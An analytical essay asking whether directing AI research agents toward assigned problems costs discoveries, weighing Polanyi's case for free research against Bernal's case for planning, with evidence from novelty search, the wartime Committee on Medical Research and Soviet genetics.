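# Does steering AI research agents toward chosen problems cost discoveries?

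## What steering a research agent means, and what would count as a cost

A research agent is an AI system that forms hypotheses, runs experiments or builds proofs, and writes up the results, over many steps and without human instruction at each one. Steering an agent means deciding what it works on. A scientist with a single question might do this, or a government with a list of national priorities. In the middle of the twentieth century, scientists argued at length about whether steering human researchers led to fewer discoveries. The new question is whether research agents would discover more if people let them choose their own problems.

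By late 2026 AI agents do a good deal of real research. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, a model it began training on August 28 had by September 21 resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing open problems. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pro² Agent*, describe agents that write code and run machine-learning experiments on their own. In biomedicine, Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that laboratories have confirmed findings by several AI systems, though each test there is slow and costly, while a computer can check many mathematical results for almost nothing. When only some ideas can be tested, someone has to choose which ones. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a hard case for funders,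 in which agents might propose the top hypotheses for an entire field along with very expensive plans for testing them. Governments are already making such choices. The US Genesis Mission, led by the Department of Energy, aims to use AI to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, reports that by July federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to it across 278 projects. In an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, the mission's head, Darío Gil, disputes reports that his office diverts other research money to the mission.

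Many people in the field expect humans to keep choosing the research problems. Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, argue that researchers will remain central to framing problems even as AI takes over exploration and execution. A speaker at an event summarized in Ai2's *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026) wanted AI to assist "without deciding on its own which directions are worth pursuing". They may well be right about who should choose, but whether steering leads to fewer discoveries is a separate question.

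### Four levels of steering

People can steer an agent by fixing the area, the problem, the approach or the workflow.

The area is the field to look in. In February 2026 the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026) set out a list that includes "Discovering Quantum Algorithms with AI". That heading fixes where a team looks and leaves open which algorithm it looks for. (Other entries are much narrower. One is to digitize eight decades of nuclear research into a searchable database, which is closer to a work order than to an area.)

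The problem is the question the agent tries to answer. *ScientistTwo* (Pfister, 2026) presents a system that takes a problem from a human expert and does the rest by itself: it establishes the best existing methods as baselines, forms hypotheses, runs experiments and puts the findings through a simulated peer review.

A person can steer an agent's approach by giving it a first idea to try. Anthropic set copies of its Claude model, which it calls automated alignment researchers (AARs), to devise and test methods for making AI models behave as intended. In one experiment, The Decoder reports, nine copies worked on the same problem, and each got its own deliberately vague starting direction. A person can also steer the approach by telling an agent what others have already tried. *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026) compares agents that were told about human-designed solutions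 with agents that were not.

The workflow is the order of steps to follow. In *The Agentic Scientist* (Ha, 2026), agents draft the task, generate ideas, plan, run experiments and write a report, while a controller program checks each stage against a rubric. The same steps work for quite different fields, so a person can fix the whole workflow without restricting the area.

These levels may affect discovery differently, even in opposite directions. Ha imposes a workflow on the grounds that fully autonomous agents have a "limited ideation radius" and tend to pursue whatever improvement is nearest. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that agents often get stuck among the wrong solutions on difficult problems, so they make the agent first write down what stands in the way of success. Both use steering to get more out of agents, but it would be a mistake to treat a result about workflows as evidence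 about assigned problems, or the reverse.

Steering can also fail, so an agent assigned one problem may in practice work on a slightly different one. Bodhisattwa Prasad Majumder, a research scientist at Ai2, argued at the institute's August event that current agents are still hard to steer through long investigations, where new results keep changing what a scientist wants done.

After the research is over, humans also decide which results to report. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, separates this decision from the choice of area and of question, and it matters a great deal for anyone counting discoveries. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each for less than $2,000. The software developer Willison (2026) pointed out that there was no news of how many other problems OpenAI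 had spent the same amount on without solving them. The announcement would have been the same whether ten out of ten attempts had succeeded or ten out of a thousand.

### Three measures of loss

The simplest measure is the total number of discoveries. It is easy to apply in mathematics, where a computer can often check a result, but it is crude because a small lemma counts as much as the proof of a famous conjecture.

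A second measure counts only breakthroughs, meaning results of unusually high impact. Studies of research funding usually define these as papers in the top 5% or top 1% of citations for their field and year. This works for comparing two groups of scientists, but it can't show that a whole field has slowed down, because 1% of papers are in the top 1% every year. It is also nearly useless for most of what research agents have found, because those results are only a few weeks old.

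For those, expert judgment has to replace citations. Epoch AI, an organization that tracks AI progress, works with mathematicians to sort a collection of unsolved problems into four tiers, as described in *About FrontierMath*. A problem in the lowest tier, "moderately interesting", must have been posed at least 10 years ago and worked on by at least two independent teams. A problem belongs in the top tier, "breakthrough", if the median mathematician would want to know about a solution even outside their own area and the solution would be a candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics. Sorting the problems before anyone has solved them removes the temptation to call a problem important or trivial because an AI solved it.

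The third measure is value to people, meaning how much better off the result makes them. A result can score high on this measure and low on the other two, or the reverse. The goal of one Genesis challenge is to make decisions about the power grid 20 to 100 times faster and to improve the cost and reliability of electricity by up to 10%. A team could achieve all of that without producing a highly cited paper. A theorem may be a breakthrough by any definition and still help nobody for fifty years. Value is the slowest of the three to measure, and somebody has to decide whose benefit counts (the Department of Energy selected its challenges for benefits to the American people). But most steering is meant to produce value, so an assessment that left it out would be biased against steering.

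### An invented example

Suppose an agent chooses its own problems in 100 runs and makes 10 discoveries, each worth 1 unit of value to people. In another 100 runs, the same agent works on problems that people chose for their usefulness and makes 7 discoveries, each worth 2 units. Steering led to three fewer discoveries but four more units of value, so whether it was worthwhile depends on whether the goal was more discoveries or more value to people.

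With other numbers steering loses on both counts. The table adds two ways for that to happen.

| 100 runs | Discoveries | Worth of each | Total worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Steered toward useful problems | 7 | 2 | 14 |
| Steered toward useful problems that are too hard | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Steered toward problems that turn out no more useful | 7 | 1 | 7 |

Steering gains value when the steered discoveries are worth more in total than the free ones, or $n_s v_s > n_f v_f$, where $n_s$ and $n_f$ are the numbers of steered and free discoveries and $v_s$ and $v_f$ are their average worth. If steering yields 7 discoveries instead of 10, a steered discovery has to be worth, on average, more than 10/7, or about 1.43, times as much as a free one. So we can't tell whether a fall in the count is a net loss without knowing how good people are at picking problems that matter.

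An average doesn't show whether any one result was a breakthrough, though. Suppose nine of the free discoveries are still worth 1 unit each, but the tenth is worth 20. The free runs now total 29 units, against 14 for the steered runs. If none of the seven steered results is a breakthrough, the one free breakthrough makes steering lose on all three measures. Defenders of free research worry about this case most, and it's very hard to test. If breakthroughs come at an average rate of one per 100 free runs, the chance that a given batch of 100 contains none is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, so an experimenter with one batch could easily miss the effect.

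Even the plain count is uncertain. If each run is treated as an independent trial, the gap between 10 and 7 has a standard error of about 4, which is larger than the gap itself. A difference of that size would reach two standard errors only with roughly 700 runs on each side.

### The comparison that is usually missing

The example gives both rows, but in practice one usually sees only the steered row or the free row. Judging whether steering loses discoveries therefore requires guessing what the same agents, with the same computing budget, would have found in the other case.

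In its release of October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers in 372 groups after giving an internal model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). That is about nine groups of results for every 100 problems. Most came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by its ChatGPT Pro service. These figures are unusually complete, but they don't show what the model would have done with the same computing time and no list of problems. It might have produced 600 minor results, or 50 results and a theory nobody had thought to ask for.

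Epoch AI offers its fixed set of problems as "something of a 'denominator'" for AI's contributions to mathematics. It is one, and it helps with Willison's complaint. But people picked every problem in the set, so it doesn't supply the free row either.

A fair comparison would have to count the time that both steered and unsteered agents spend on failed attempts. The three-hour figure is an average over results, and failed attempts also used computing time. In biology, the comparison would also have to include laboratory time, which may run out long before computing time does. Both kinds of agent would also need the same standard for what counts as a result, because an agent that chooses its own problems can produce more results by choosing easy ones.

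Some of the difference may come from problems that have no solution. Epoch AI guesses that at least 10% and probably less than 40% of the problems in its set are unsolvable. An agent under strict instructions keeps working on such a problem even when it stops looking promising, while a free agent can abandon it. This is a real cost of steering, but it is easy to reduce by letting the agent give up.

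Other people are working on the same questions as the agents. Epoch AI had to drop one problem while it was still building its problem set because a human solution appeared. If steering makes an agent miss a discovery that someone else makes six months later, the loss is a six-month delay.

### Three positions, and the facts that divide them

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, held that researchers discover more by following their own judgment than any planner could direct them to. The crystallographer J. D. Bernal held that a society can get more good out of research by directing it toward human needs. A third position is that every research agent is already steered, because its training, tools and first prompt point it toward some problems before anyone assigns it one, so the only real choice is which kind of steering to use.

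Much of this is a disagreement about values, or about words. But the positions also part on matters of fact:

- Do human researchers make more breakthroughs when their funders specify less? Polanyi's argument needs the answer to be yes. Bernal's can survive a modest yes, if directed results are worth enough more per discovery.
- What does it cost to move a researcher to a new problem? People leave expertise behind when they change subjects. An agent brings the same training to every problem, so the human figure may overstate the loss.
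- How often do targeted projects have spillovers, meaning results useful for a problem other than the funded one? If they often do, a planner who picks the wrong target loses less than Polanyi feared.
- How important are the discoveries that agents make on problems people picked? A good record would show that steering leaves room for breakthroughs. It would not show how many more a free agent might have made.
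- Where do agents go when nobody chooses for them? If they range widely, there is something for steering to destroy. If they cluster around a few familiar topics, an assigned problem may take them further afield than they would have gone alone.
- Does steering make an agent less able, or only point it elsewhere? Safety training can carry an "alignment tax", capability that a model loses or extra computing that it needs. If an assigned problem has a similar effect, steering costs something even when people choose well.

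## The case for letting researchers choose

When scientists choose their own problems, each of them can seem to be going a separate way. Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, argued that they are in fact cooperating closely, and that a central planner would wreck the cooperation. His argument runs roughly like this:

- No one person knows which problems are ripe, meaning that someone could solve them now. Many scientists each know a little about it, and they can't put everything they know into words.
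- Scientists coordinate by responding to one another's published results.
- Nobody can foresee what practical use a discovery will have.
- So a central authority can stop science, but it can't shape it.

### Scattered knowledge and the jigsaw puzzle

Polanyi argued that no scientist soundly understands more than a tiny fraction of science. Each can judge their own subject and a bit of the subjects next to it. Because these areas overlap, scientists as a body can compare work in astronomy with work in medicine, although hardly any individual could. Good scientists use this local knowledge to find problems that match their ability, since a problem that is too easy wastes some of it and one that is too hard wastes all of it. Some of the knowledge is also tacit. Polanyi held that nobody can fully explain the methods of research, so novices have to learn them by working alongside a master. A planner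 therefore couldn't collect what scientists know by sending them a questionnaire.

Polanyi tests whether people doing the same task are coordinating by imagining them isolated from one another. Women shelling peas would shell just as many in separate rooms, but scientists would soon run out of worthwhile problems, because new problems come from other people's results.

He compares science to a giant jigsaw puzzle that a group of helpers must finish as fast as possible. They do best by working on one puzzle in sight of each other, so that each time somebody fits a piece, the others look for the next step it makes possible. Dividing the pieces equally among them is hopeless, since few pieces in any one share fit together, and giving each helper a complete set is hardly better than leaving the job to the best of them. If one person told everyone where to put their pieces, the helpers would stop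 using their own judgment, and the group would be only as good as that person. Scientists follow each other's progress by reading papers and adjust their own work in response, much as buyers and sellers adjust to each other by watching prices.

Fehér, in *Science and Liberalism*, objects that the puzzle shows only that direction is unnecessary, not that it does harm. This is mostly right. The harm depends on the director seeing less of the puzzle than the helpers do and not letting them place a piece without permission. A director who just said "some of you start with the sky" would do little damage and might help.

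### Relativity and the limits of foresight

In January 1945 Polanyi and the philosopher Bertrand Russell appeared on a BBC discussion program, where someone asked them what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. *The Republic of Science* recounts that neither could think of any, though Einstein had published the theory forty years earlier. A few months later the first atomic bomb exploded, releasing energy from mass in line with $E = mc^2$. Einstein couldn't have been aiming at this, because a dozen or more major discoveries had to come first. Polanyi concluded that anyone who had tried to direct physics toward useful results in 1900 would have had no reason to favor relativity.

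The example proves less than it seems to. Thousands of people on the Manhattan Project could have answered the BBC's question in January 1945, had secrecy allowed it, and the project was about as directed as research gets. Polanyi could reply that he excluded industrial and government laboratories from his argument and accepted that scientists may willingly turn to public tasks in an emergency. But those exceptions narrow his premise to a claim about the distant uses of basic research, which has little bearing on whether a funder can pick a useful problem that is five years from a solution.

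From this Polanyi drew his best-known line: "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." His example of killing was the Soviet Union, which stopped research in genetics for twenty-five years. His evidence that science cannot be shaped is weaker. In 1945 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, asked its committees to list subjects that British universities were neglecting. Polanyi helped compile the list for chemistry and thought it vague and trivial. It called for a strong school of analytic chemistry, but he never heard about this at Manchester, where he was professor of physical chemistry. He considered the episode nearly a proof that no central authority can improve on what scientists do spontaneously. But the universities were free to ignore the lists, and by his account they did, so the episode was a weak test of whether a central authority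 can direct research.

Polanyi also wanted less freedom for researchers than his rhetoric suggests. He thought funders should move money from exhausted fields to growing ones, as long as they followed scientific opinion. He therefore accepted what the previous section calls steering by area, if scientists did the steering. He objected to outsiders who steered research toward practical goals, and to any central body that assigned problems, even one made up of scientists.

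### The quarrel over planned science

Polanyi had argued this since the 1930s. Fehér traces the argument partly to Polanyi's 1935 visit to the Soviet Union, where the Bolshevik leader Nikolai Bukharin told him that the distinction between pure and applied science was only a product of capitalism. In 1939 Bernal published his case for planned research, *The Social Function of Science*. The zoologist John Baker and Polanyi each wrote a reply. Baker wrote to 49 scientists to propose a society to defend free research, and early in 1941 he, Polanyi and the botanist Arthur Tansley drafted its principles.

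The Society for Freedom in Science (1953) set out those principles in a pamphlet, and every member had to agree to them. It said university scientists should be free to choose their own problems "within their subjects". Although the Society was the organized opposition to planning, it tolerated a fair amount of steering. It called controlled teamwork "essential for some problems" and saw nothing wrong with a university hiring someone to join a team working on a set problem, since nobody had to apply. It objected only to making this the normal condition of a university job.

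By 1953 the society had 224 members, fewer than half its wartime strength, and it attributed the decline to its side having won. Fehér thinks the fight with Stalinism damaged Polanyi's argument. Facing an extreme opponent, Polanyi idealized science as a community of people interested only in truth, and most of his argument works only against direct orders from the state. It is much weaker against looser influence, such as a funder offering money for work on a topic.

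### Foss against grand challenges

In *Grand Challenges, Pasteur's Quadrant, and the Knowledge Problem* (2026), the management scholar Nicolai Foss attacks a looser influence of that kind, the practice of organizing research around problems such as climate change, pandemics and inequality.

Foss grants that practical problems can lead to deep discoveries, as when Louis Pasteur's work on fermentation and infectious disease transformed biology. That doesn't mean a ministry can tell in advance which practical problems will be fruitful, and Pasteur was free to follow his questions wherever they led. The Apollo program isn't a good model either, because it was an engineering project with one customer and an obvious test of success, whether astronauts reached the Moon. A government can know that climate change matters without knowing which discoveries would solve it, because some of that knowledge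 doesn't exist yet.

Foss's best point is that a successful mission has visible results, while the discoveries researchers would have made on other work leave no record, so histories of directed research make it look better than it is. Those lost discoveries are the missing row of the previous section's table, and Foss is right that advocates of missions rarely try to fill it in. But his own examples have the same problem. He cites quantum mechanics, molecular genetics and information theory as advances whose uses nobody planned, and doesn't count the free research that led nowhere. Claude Shannon also worked out information theory at Bell Labs, which belonged to a telephone company. Settling the matter requires comparisons between looser and tighter funding, such as the studies of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and the US Air Force. Foss's own conclusion is moderate. He thinks a healthy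 research system should include work on recognized challenges, as long as the rest of research isn't organized around them.

### Novelty search

We can't test historical arguments like these by rerunning history without the planner, but we can run the same software search many times, with and without a goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, did this with evolutionary algorithms, programs that keep a population of candidate solutions, copy the best ones with small random changes, and repeat. Normally "best" means closest to the goal, but the way to a goal may lead away from it at first. Someone with their fingers stuck in a woven finger trap has to push them further in to get them out, so a search that rewarded only outward movement would throw away every attempt that was on the right track. Lehman and Stanley call such problems deceptive.

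Their alternative, novelty search, rewards candidates for doing something new:

1. Record what each candidate did, whether or not it was any good. For a robot in a maze, they recorded where it ended up.
2. Compare this with what the rest of the population did and with an archive of earlier behaviors. The novelty score is the average distance to the $k$ most similar ones, $\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbor of $x$.
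3. Breed from the candidates with the highest scores, and add any that are new enough to the archive.
4. Check whether a candidate has reached the goal, but only to know when to stop.

Rewarding novelty can win when the goal lies just behind a wall. Suppose robot A drives into a dead end and stops 5 units from the goal, while robot B sets off around the wall and stops 60 units away. A search that rewards closeness breeds from A and drops B, and A's descendants keep pressing against the wall. A search that rewards novelty scores each robot by its average distance to its $k = 3$ nearest neighbors. Many robots have already ended up in the dead end, so A's nearest neighbors are perhaps 1, 1 and 4 units away, for a score of 2. No robot has stopped near B, whose nearest neighbors are 20, 30 and 40 units away, so B scores 30 and breeds. B's descendants have to stop somewhere new to score well, and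 eventually one reaches the goal.

In the experiment, small neural networks steered simulated robots that could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal. Lehman and Stanley kept the algorithm and settings the same and changed only the reward. They also tried selecting robots at random, to check that novelty search wasn't just equivalent to random selection.

| Maze | Rewarding novelty | Rewarding closeness | Random selection |
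|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, runs solved | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Medium, average robots tested before a solution | 18,274 | 56,334 | not reported |
| Hard, runs solved | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tried |

On the hard maze, rewarding progress toward the goal worked no better than choosing at random. Novelty search also did better than rewarding progress at teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk, with the robot covering 4.04 meters on average compared with 2.88.

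The result with the walls removed matters just as much for steering research, because it shows that novelty search needed limits. Once robots could leave the maze, they could always do something new by wandering further into the empty space outside, and they learned nothing about mazes by doing so. Someone also had to decide what counted as new. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, so that robots in quite different places looked alike, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. The search was therefore free only within an area that people had fixed quite tightly. Lehman and Stanley warn readers not to conclude that novelty search is "better" than pursuing a goal.

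Later researchers mostly kept novelty and restored the goal. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) notes that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains, and combines it with both a goal and human choices along the way. *Enhanced Optimization with Composite Objectives and Novelty Selection* (2018) credits such combinations with extending novelty search to more complex tasks. The strongest theoretical support comes from *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* by Qian, Xue and Wang (2024), who studied an algorithm that keeps the best solution it has found of each kind. They proved that on two classes of hard problems, it reaches essentially the best approximation that any fast algorithm can guarantee, while an algorithm that uses only the score needs exponential time on some instances. The different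 kinds of solution serve as stepping stones. The algorithm still measures quality, so the proof shows that variety helps a search with a goal.

Language models complicate this argument because they don't make blind changes. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 15 language models repeatedly improve solutions to eight tasks, such as planning a short route through 60 cities. The novelty of a model's solutions did not predict its final performance. The best models made frequent small improvements close to solutions that already worked, and novelty helped only when the search stayed near those solutions. Most of the models were older and the tasks had clear scores, so the finding applies more to improving an answer than to choosing a question.

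Deception is still a problem for newer models. In *An Important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers*, Ran, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 161 runs in which such models designed molecules, wrote fast code for graphics chips or picked out key points in a network. In 55.3% of the runs, the search had narrowed to a few underlying ideas and stopped improving, well short of a known solution and with at least 30% of its budget unused. Including runs with weaker evidence of this, the figure was 78.3%. A run could keep producing new molecules that were all variations on one idea. Adding variety by turning up the randomness, mixing several models or searching the web barely helped, and 73.8% of 65 molecule runs with added variety still showed signs of being stuck. Telling the model a better idea, which is steering by approach, helped in some runs.

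### Which premises hold for machines

No one person knows which problems are ripe, largely because humans can read only so many papers. A single AI model, by contrast, has learned something about nearly every field, and all its copies start out with the same knowledge. Each copy then learns from its own experiments, but that new knowledge stays scattered only until someone shares the records.

Polanyi's point about tacit knowledge holds up better for AI agents, but that knowledge no longer obstructs a planner. *The Little Scientist* (2026) describes an agent that followed the steps of the scientific method and discovered a competitive algorithm for finding patterns in DNA. Tests showed that the steps contributed little. The agents had really been "sampling what training had placed in the weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. Nobody can write that knowledge out as rules, any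 more than Polanyi's master scientist could. But whoever holds the weights can copy them in minutes and apply the same skill to any problem, without an apprenticeship.

Whether agents need to coordinate depends on the problems, and Polanyi's isolation test is a good way to find out. The agents that worked through OpenAI's list of mathematics problems, mostly alone, didn't need to see each other's work. Their task was like Polanyi's example of shelling peas, where assigning the work centrally does very little harm. When each result changes the next question, research is more like his jigsaw puzzle, and a fixed division of labor should hurt. Even then, spontaneous coordination works only if the agents notice different things. Copies of one model reading the same records may all try the same next step, and the narrowing that Ran and colleagues measured suggests this is a real danger. If so,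 a director who spread the agents out could do better than leaving them alone, the opposite of what Polanyi expected.

Polanyi also thought scientists do their best work on the problems that excite them most. That is true of people, but there's no obvious reason an AI agent would try harder on a problem because it had chosen it.

Polanyi's premise that nobody can foresee the uses of a discovery is the one that depends least on who does the research. A better forecaster would see a bit further, but no amount of reading can reveal what a future result will contain. An agent that chooses its own problems can't foresee the uses either, so the premise only supports trying many different things, which a director can arrange as well as anyone. To justify letting researchers choose, Polanyi also needs to claim that a researcher's sense of what is interesting leads to good problems more often than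 a planner's sense of what is useful. For scientists, he could point to years of training in a tradition that rewards originality and punishes nonsense. Trusting an agent's taste in problems would require separate evidence.

### A director who can read everything

Research agents also give the planner a new advantage, because they can leave a complete record of their work, including the failures that human scientists seldom publish. The planner could have another AI read the whole record every night. The planner would then know more about the state of the research than any single agent, which Polanyi said a central authority could never do.

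Defenders of free research can reply that nobody can tell whether a problem is ripe until they work on it, because the records contain only what agents have already learned. Recent work on AI research gives this some support. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) argues that a search relying only on a language model can produce valid candidates without reliably identifying which ones deserve an expensive test. The goal may also need to change along the way. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025) treats finding the right objective for a project as a separate search, done by trial and error. *AgentDiscover* (2026) lets the agent decide during a run which directions to revisit and which to abandon.

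The reply is correct, but it supports less freedom than Polanyi wanted. It is a good argument for letting an agent change course or give up once it has started, but it doesn't show that the agent should also choose where to start. A director, like anyone else, can find out which problems are ripe by having someone try them. OpenAI didn't need to know in advance which of its problems could be solved, because it could try them all. That works in mathematics, where an attempt takes few resources. Polanyi's argument is strongest in a field where one test takes six months of laboratory time, because nobody can try everything and the judgment of whoever is closest to the work matters much more.

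## The case for directing research toward human needs

J. D. Bernal thought that whoever paid for research was already directing it, whereas Polanyi treated freedom as the normal state of science and planning as an intrusion. In the 1930s the money came mostly from industry and the state, including the armed forces, so scientists worked on what those sponsors wanted. On Bernal's view, a country that refuses to plan its research still has priorities, but nobody has to defend them.

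Bernal (1938), in *The Social Function of Science*, an essay he expanded into the book of the same name a year later, sorts the world's evils into two groups. People could already have ended hunger and cut working hours, and these evils continued "solely because we are tied to out-of-date political and economic systems". Others, such as many diseases, still needed discoveries, which he expected from a well-funded scientific effort. He thought neglecting that research was a choice, and only a step away from letting people starve. (Only the second group supports steering research. If everyone could already have had enough to eat, the hungry needed different politics more than they needed new science.)

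J. D. Bernal estimated that Britain spent at most 0.1% of its national income on science in the mid-1930s, compared with 0.6% in the United States (Rose and Rose, 2017, *Red Scientist*). An early review of his book *The Social Function of Science*, published under the same title, picked out two more of the book's complaints, that universities did not coordinate their research and that biology was short of money.

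Bernal did not want a ministry to direct scientists' daily work. In science, he wrote, "Not orders, but advice, determine action", which is consistent with Polanyi's view. He also accepted that science produces "unpredictable radical changes", but held that exact knowledge is "not the only alternative to no knowledge at all". He was writing about forecasting social change, but this is also a good reply to Polanyi's story about relativity. A planner who can't predict what a study of wheat diseases will find still knows that it is more likely to help farmers than a study of double stars. A plan can also set aside money for basic research without naming the result.

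Bernal was a Communist who thought science could develop fully only after capitalism, and he praised Soviet science for decades. But his argument for planning turned out not to depend on his politics. Rose and Rose describe how governments and the OECD, a group of rich countries, later adopted his view of science's social role without its class politics.

### Who decides what people need

Bernal said little about how a planner would find out what people need. The philosopher Philip Kitcher offered an answer in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). He calls science "well-ordered" when its agenda matches the one that an ideal group of citizens, representing the different outlooks in their society, would reach as follows:

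1. Experts explain what each line of research has found and where it might lead.
2. The citizens hear what the others need and revise their own wishes. Kitcher calls the results "tutored" preferences.
3. They agree on which outcomes matter and how much.
4. Experts estimate how likely each project is to produce those outcomes.
5. The citizens settle on a budget and a set of projects, within moral limits on how scientists may do the work.

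Kitcher meant this meeting as a standard for judging real institutions, and he didn't expect anyone to hold it for every grant. He rejected a simple vote because uninformed voters might drop valuable research they had never heard of. Curiosity counts too, since the citizens may well want to know how the universe began.

Under this procedure, citizens judge what matters and scientists judge what is feasible, so nobody has to know both. Suppose a cure for disease A would help 1,000,000 people and a cure for disease B would help 10,000, and experts put the chance of success at 10% for A and 50% for B. The expected number of people helped is $0.1 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 100{,}000$ for A and $0.5 \times 10{,}000 = 5{,}000$ for B. Even if the experts had overestimated A's chances tenfold, the expected number for A would be 10,000, still twice that for B. Planners can therefore be poor forecasters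 and still choose well when needs differ this much in size. Polanyi's doubts about planners matter much more when needs are similar in size, because the choice then depends on the forecasts.

### The wartime Committee on Medical Research

The best historical example of directed research comes from the Second World War. Before 1940 the US government paid for very little research outside agriculture. In 1941 President Roosevelt set up an Office of Scientific Research and Development, and within it a Committee on Medical Research to deal with the medical problems of the armed forces. Gross and Sampat (2025), in *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, collected the records of all its contracts. The committee worked like this:

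1. The Army and Navy brought it their medical problems, which ranged from malaria and burns to the lack of oxygen at high altitude.
2. It told universities, hospitals and companies which problems had priority, and asked for proposals.
3. More than thirty panels of medical researchers and military officers reviewed the proposals. Each proposal got a letter grade, and the committee usually followed the panels' advice.
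4. During the work, it held meetings of investigators, circulated their progress reports, and extended or ended projects as results came in.
5. For new treatments, it often paid for clinical trials as well, and helped to get successful ones into use.

The military named the problems, and researchers proposed ways to solve them. The committee signed about 570 contracts worth around $400 million in today's money, roughly what the United States spent on four hours of fighting.

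Its most famous success was penicillin. Alexander Fleming discovered the drug in 1928, but it then "languished in laboratories", according to MIT Technology Review's *Medicine's Manhattan Project* (1999). By the summer of 1941, a team at Oxford under Howard Florey and Ernst Chain had shown that it could cure deadly infections. They had grown the mold in bedpans and recovered some of the drug from patients' urine.

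The committee mostly provided organization. It persuaded companies to take part, passed information between them and a government laboratory in Illinois that knew how to grow mold in deep tanks, and settled their quarrels. Once the companies could make enough penicillin to test, the committee paid for and coordinated the trials. Another agency, the War Production Board, then contacted 175 possible manufacturers, worked with 20 of them, and supplied equipment and expertise. At the start of the war, nobody could make enough penicillin to treat one patient. By 1944, American factories could meet the military's needs, and National Geographic's *How World War II put penicillin into every pharmacy* reports 2.3 million doses for the D-Day landings alone.

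The committee thought chemists were more likely to mass-produce penicillin by synthesizing it than manufacturers were by growing it. It spent heavily on synthesis, which failed. But it had supported both routes, so its bad forecast wasted money but did not prevent the drug from being mass-produced.

Its record elsewhere was mixed. The malaria program identified or made over 14,000 compounds in search of a replacement for quinine. It struggled to find one during the war, though it established that an older drug was safe and effective. The ratio of deaths from disease to deaths from injury fell from about 1 in the First World War to 0.07 in the Second, but general improvements in medicine must account for some of the drop.

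The committee's papers also did well on citations, the usual measure of a breakthrough. They were about twice as likely as other papers on the same subject from the same year to be among the 10% most cited, and nearly four times as likely to be among the top 1%. They were also more likely to combine subjects that nobody had combined before. These results are evidence against the view that assigned problems produce only routine work. They don't show that direction caused the difference, because expert panels had picked the proposals and the committee could recruit some of the best researchers in the country.

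### What the committee owed to free research

Vannevar Bush, who ran the wartime research office, drew nearly the opposite lesson from its success. Sampat recounts in *Taking Stock* that Bush's 1945 report to the government stressed how many wartime advances had relied on basic research from before the war. Bush also argued that basic research is hard to plan. Senator Harley Kilgore wanted more planning and political control of peacetime research. But the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which took over the committee's remaining medical contracts, followed Bush's philosophy and let scientists propose their own topics. Cassius Van Slyke, who ran the NIH's new grants program, wrote in 1946 that wartime researchers had often had to pass by promising "bypaths", which in normal times often "lead to more important findings than do the roads from which they branch".

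Bush was right about penicillin. No committee could have ordered its mass production if Fleming hadn't noticed what a mold did to bacteria, and no planner in 1928 would have asked him to look. But the discovery then went largely undeveloped for more than a decade. Even after Oxford had shown that the drug worked, someone had to get competing companies and government laboratories to share what they knew, which scientists following their own interests were unlikely to do.

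Gross and Sampat looked at publications from 1930 to 1970 and found that, among the subjects the committee funded, those with little prewar research, such as antibiotics and steroids, grew substantially during and after the war, while established ones mostly continued on their earlier path. This suggests the committee did more than use up old discoveries, since otherwise its influence might have been largest in fields with plenty of earlier research. Basic research grew along with applied research. In the 1950s, the kinds of drugs the committee had worked on also yielded one or two more new products a year than other kinds.

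These comparisons are between research topics, so they can't separate new research from research that moved from other topics. A chemist who took up antibiotics in 1946 gave up other work. The data also omit Van Slyke's bypaths, because nobody followed them. The committee's record therefore shows that a directed program can open new fields, which would have surprised Polanyi, but not that American medicine made more discoveries in total than it would have without direction.

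Bush's objection does limit how much research a country should direct. A program that turns old discoveries into treatments needs a supply of them, and a four-year program can rely on existing discoveries more safely than a forty-year one. That is a reason to keep some research free at all times, which Bernal accepted.

### Soviet genetics

The usual counterexample to Bernal, given by Polanyi, is the destruction of genetics in the Soviet Union. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist with Stalin's support, claimed that growing conditions could change a crop's heredity and dismissed genetics as false science. The police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. In August 1948 Lysenko announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his position, and Soviet institutes stopped teaching and studying genetics.

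The Soviet state had set its biologists a reasonable problem, which was to grow more food. Vavilov was working on it too, and had collected seeds from around the world to breed better crops. American breeders with the same aim used genetics to develop hybrid corn. The state did damage by deciding the answer in advance and punishing people who reported a different one. Bernal's argument for choosing problems doesn't require either of these.

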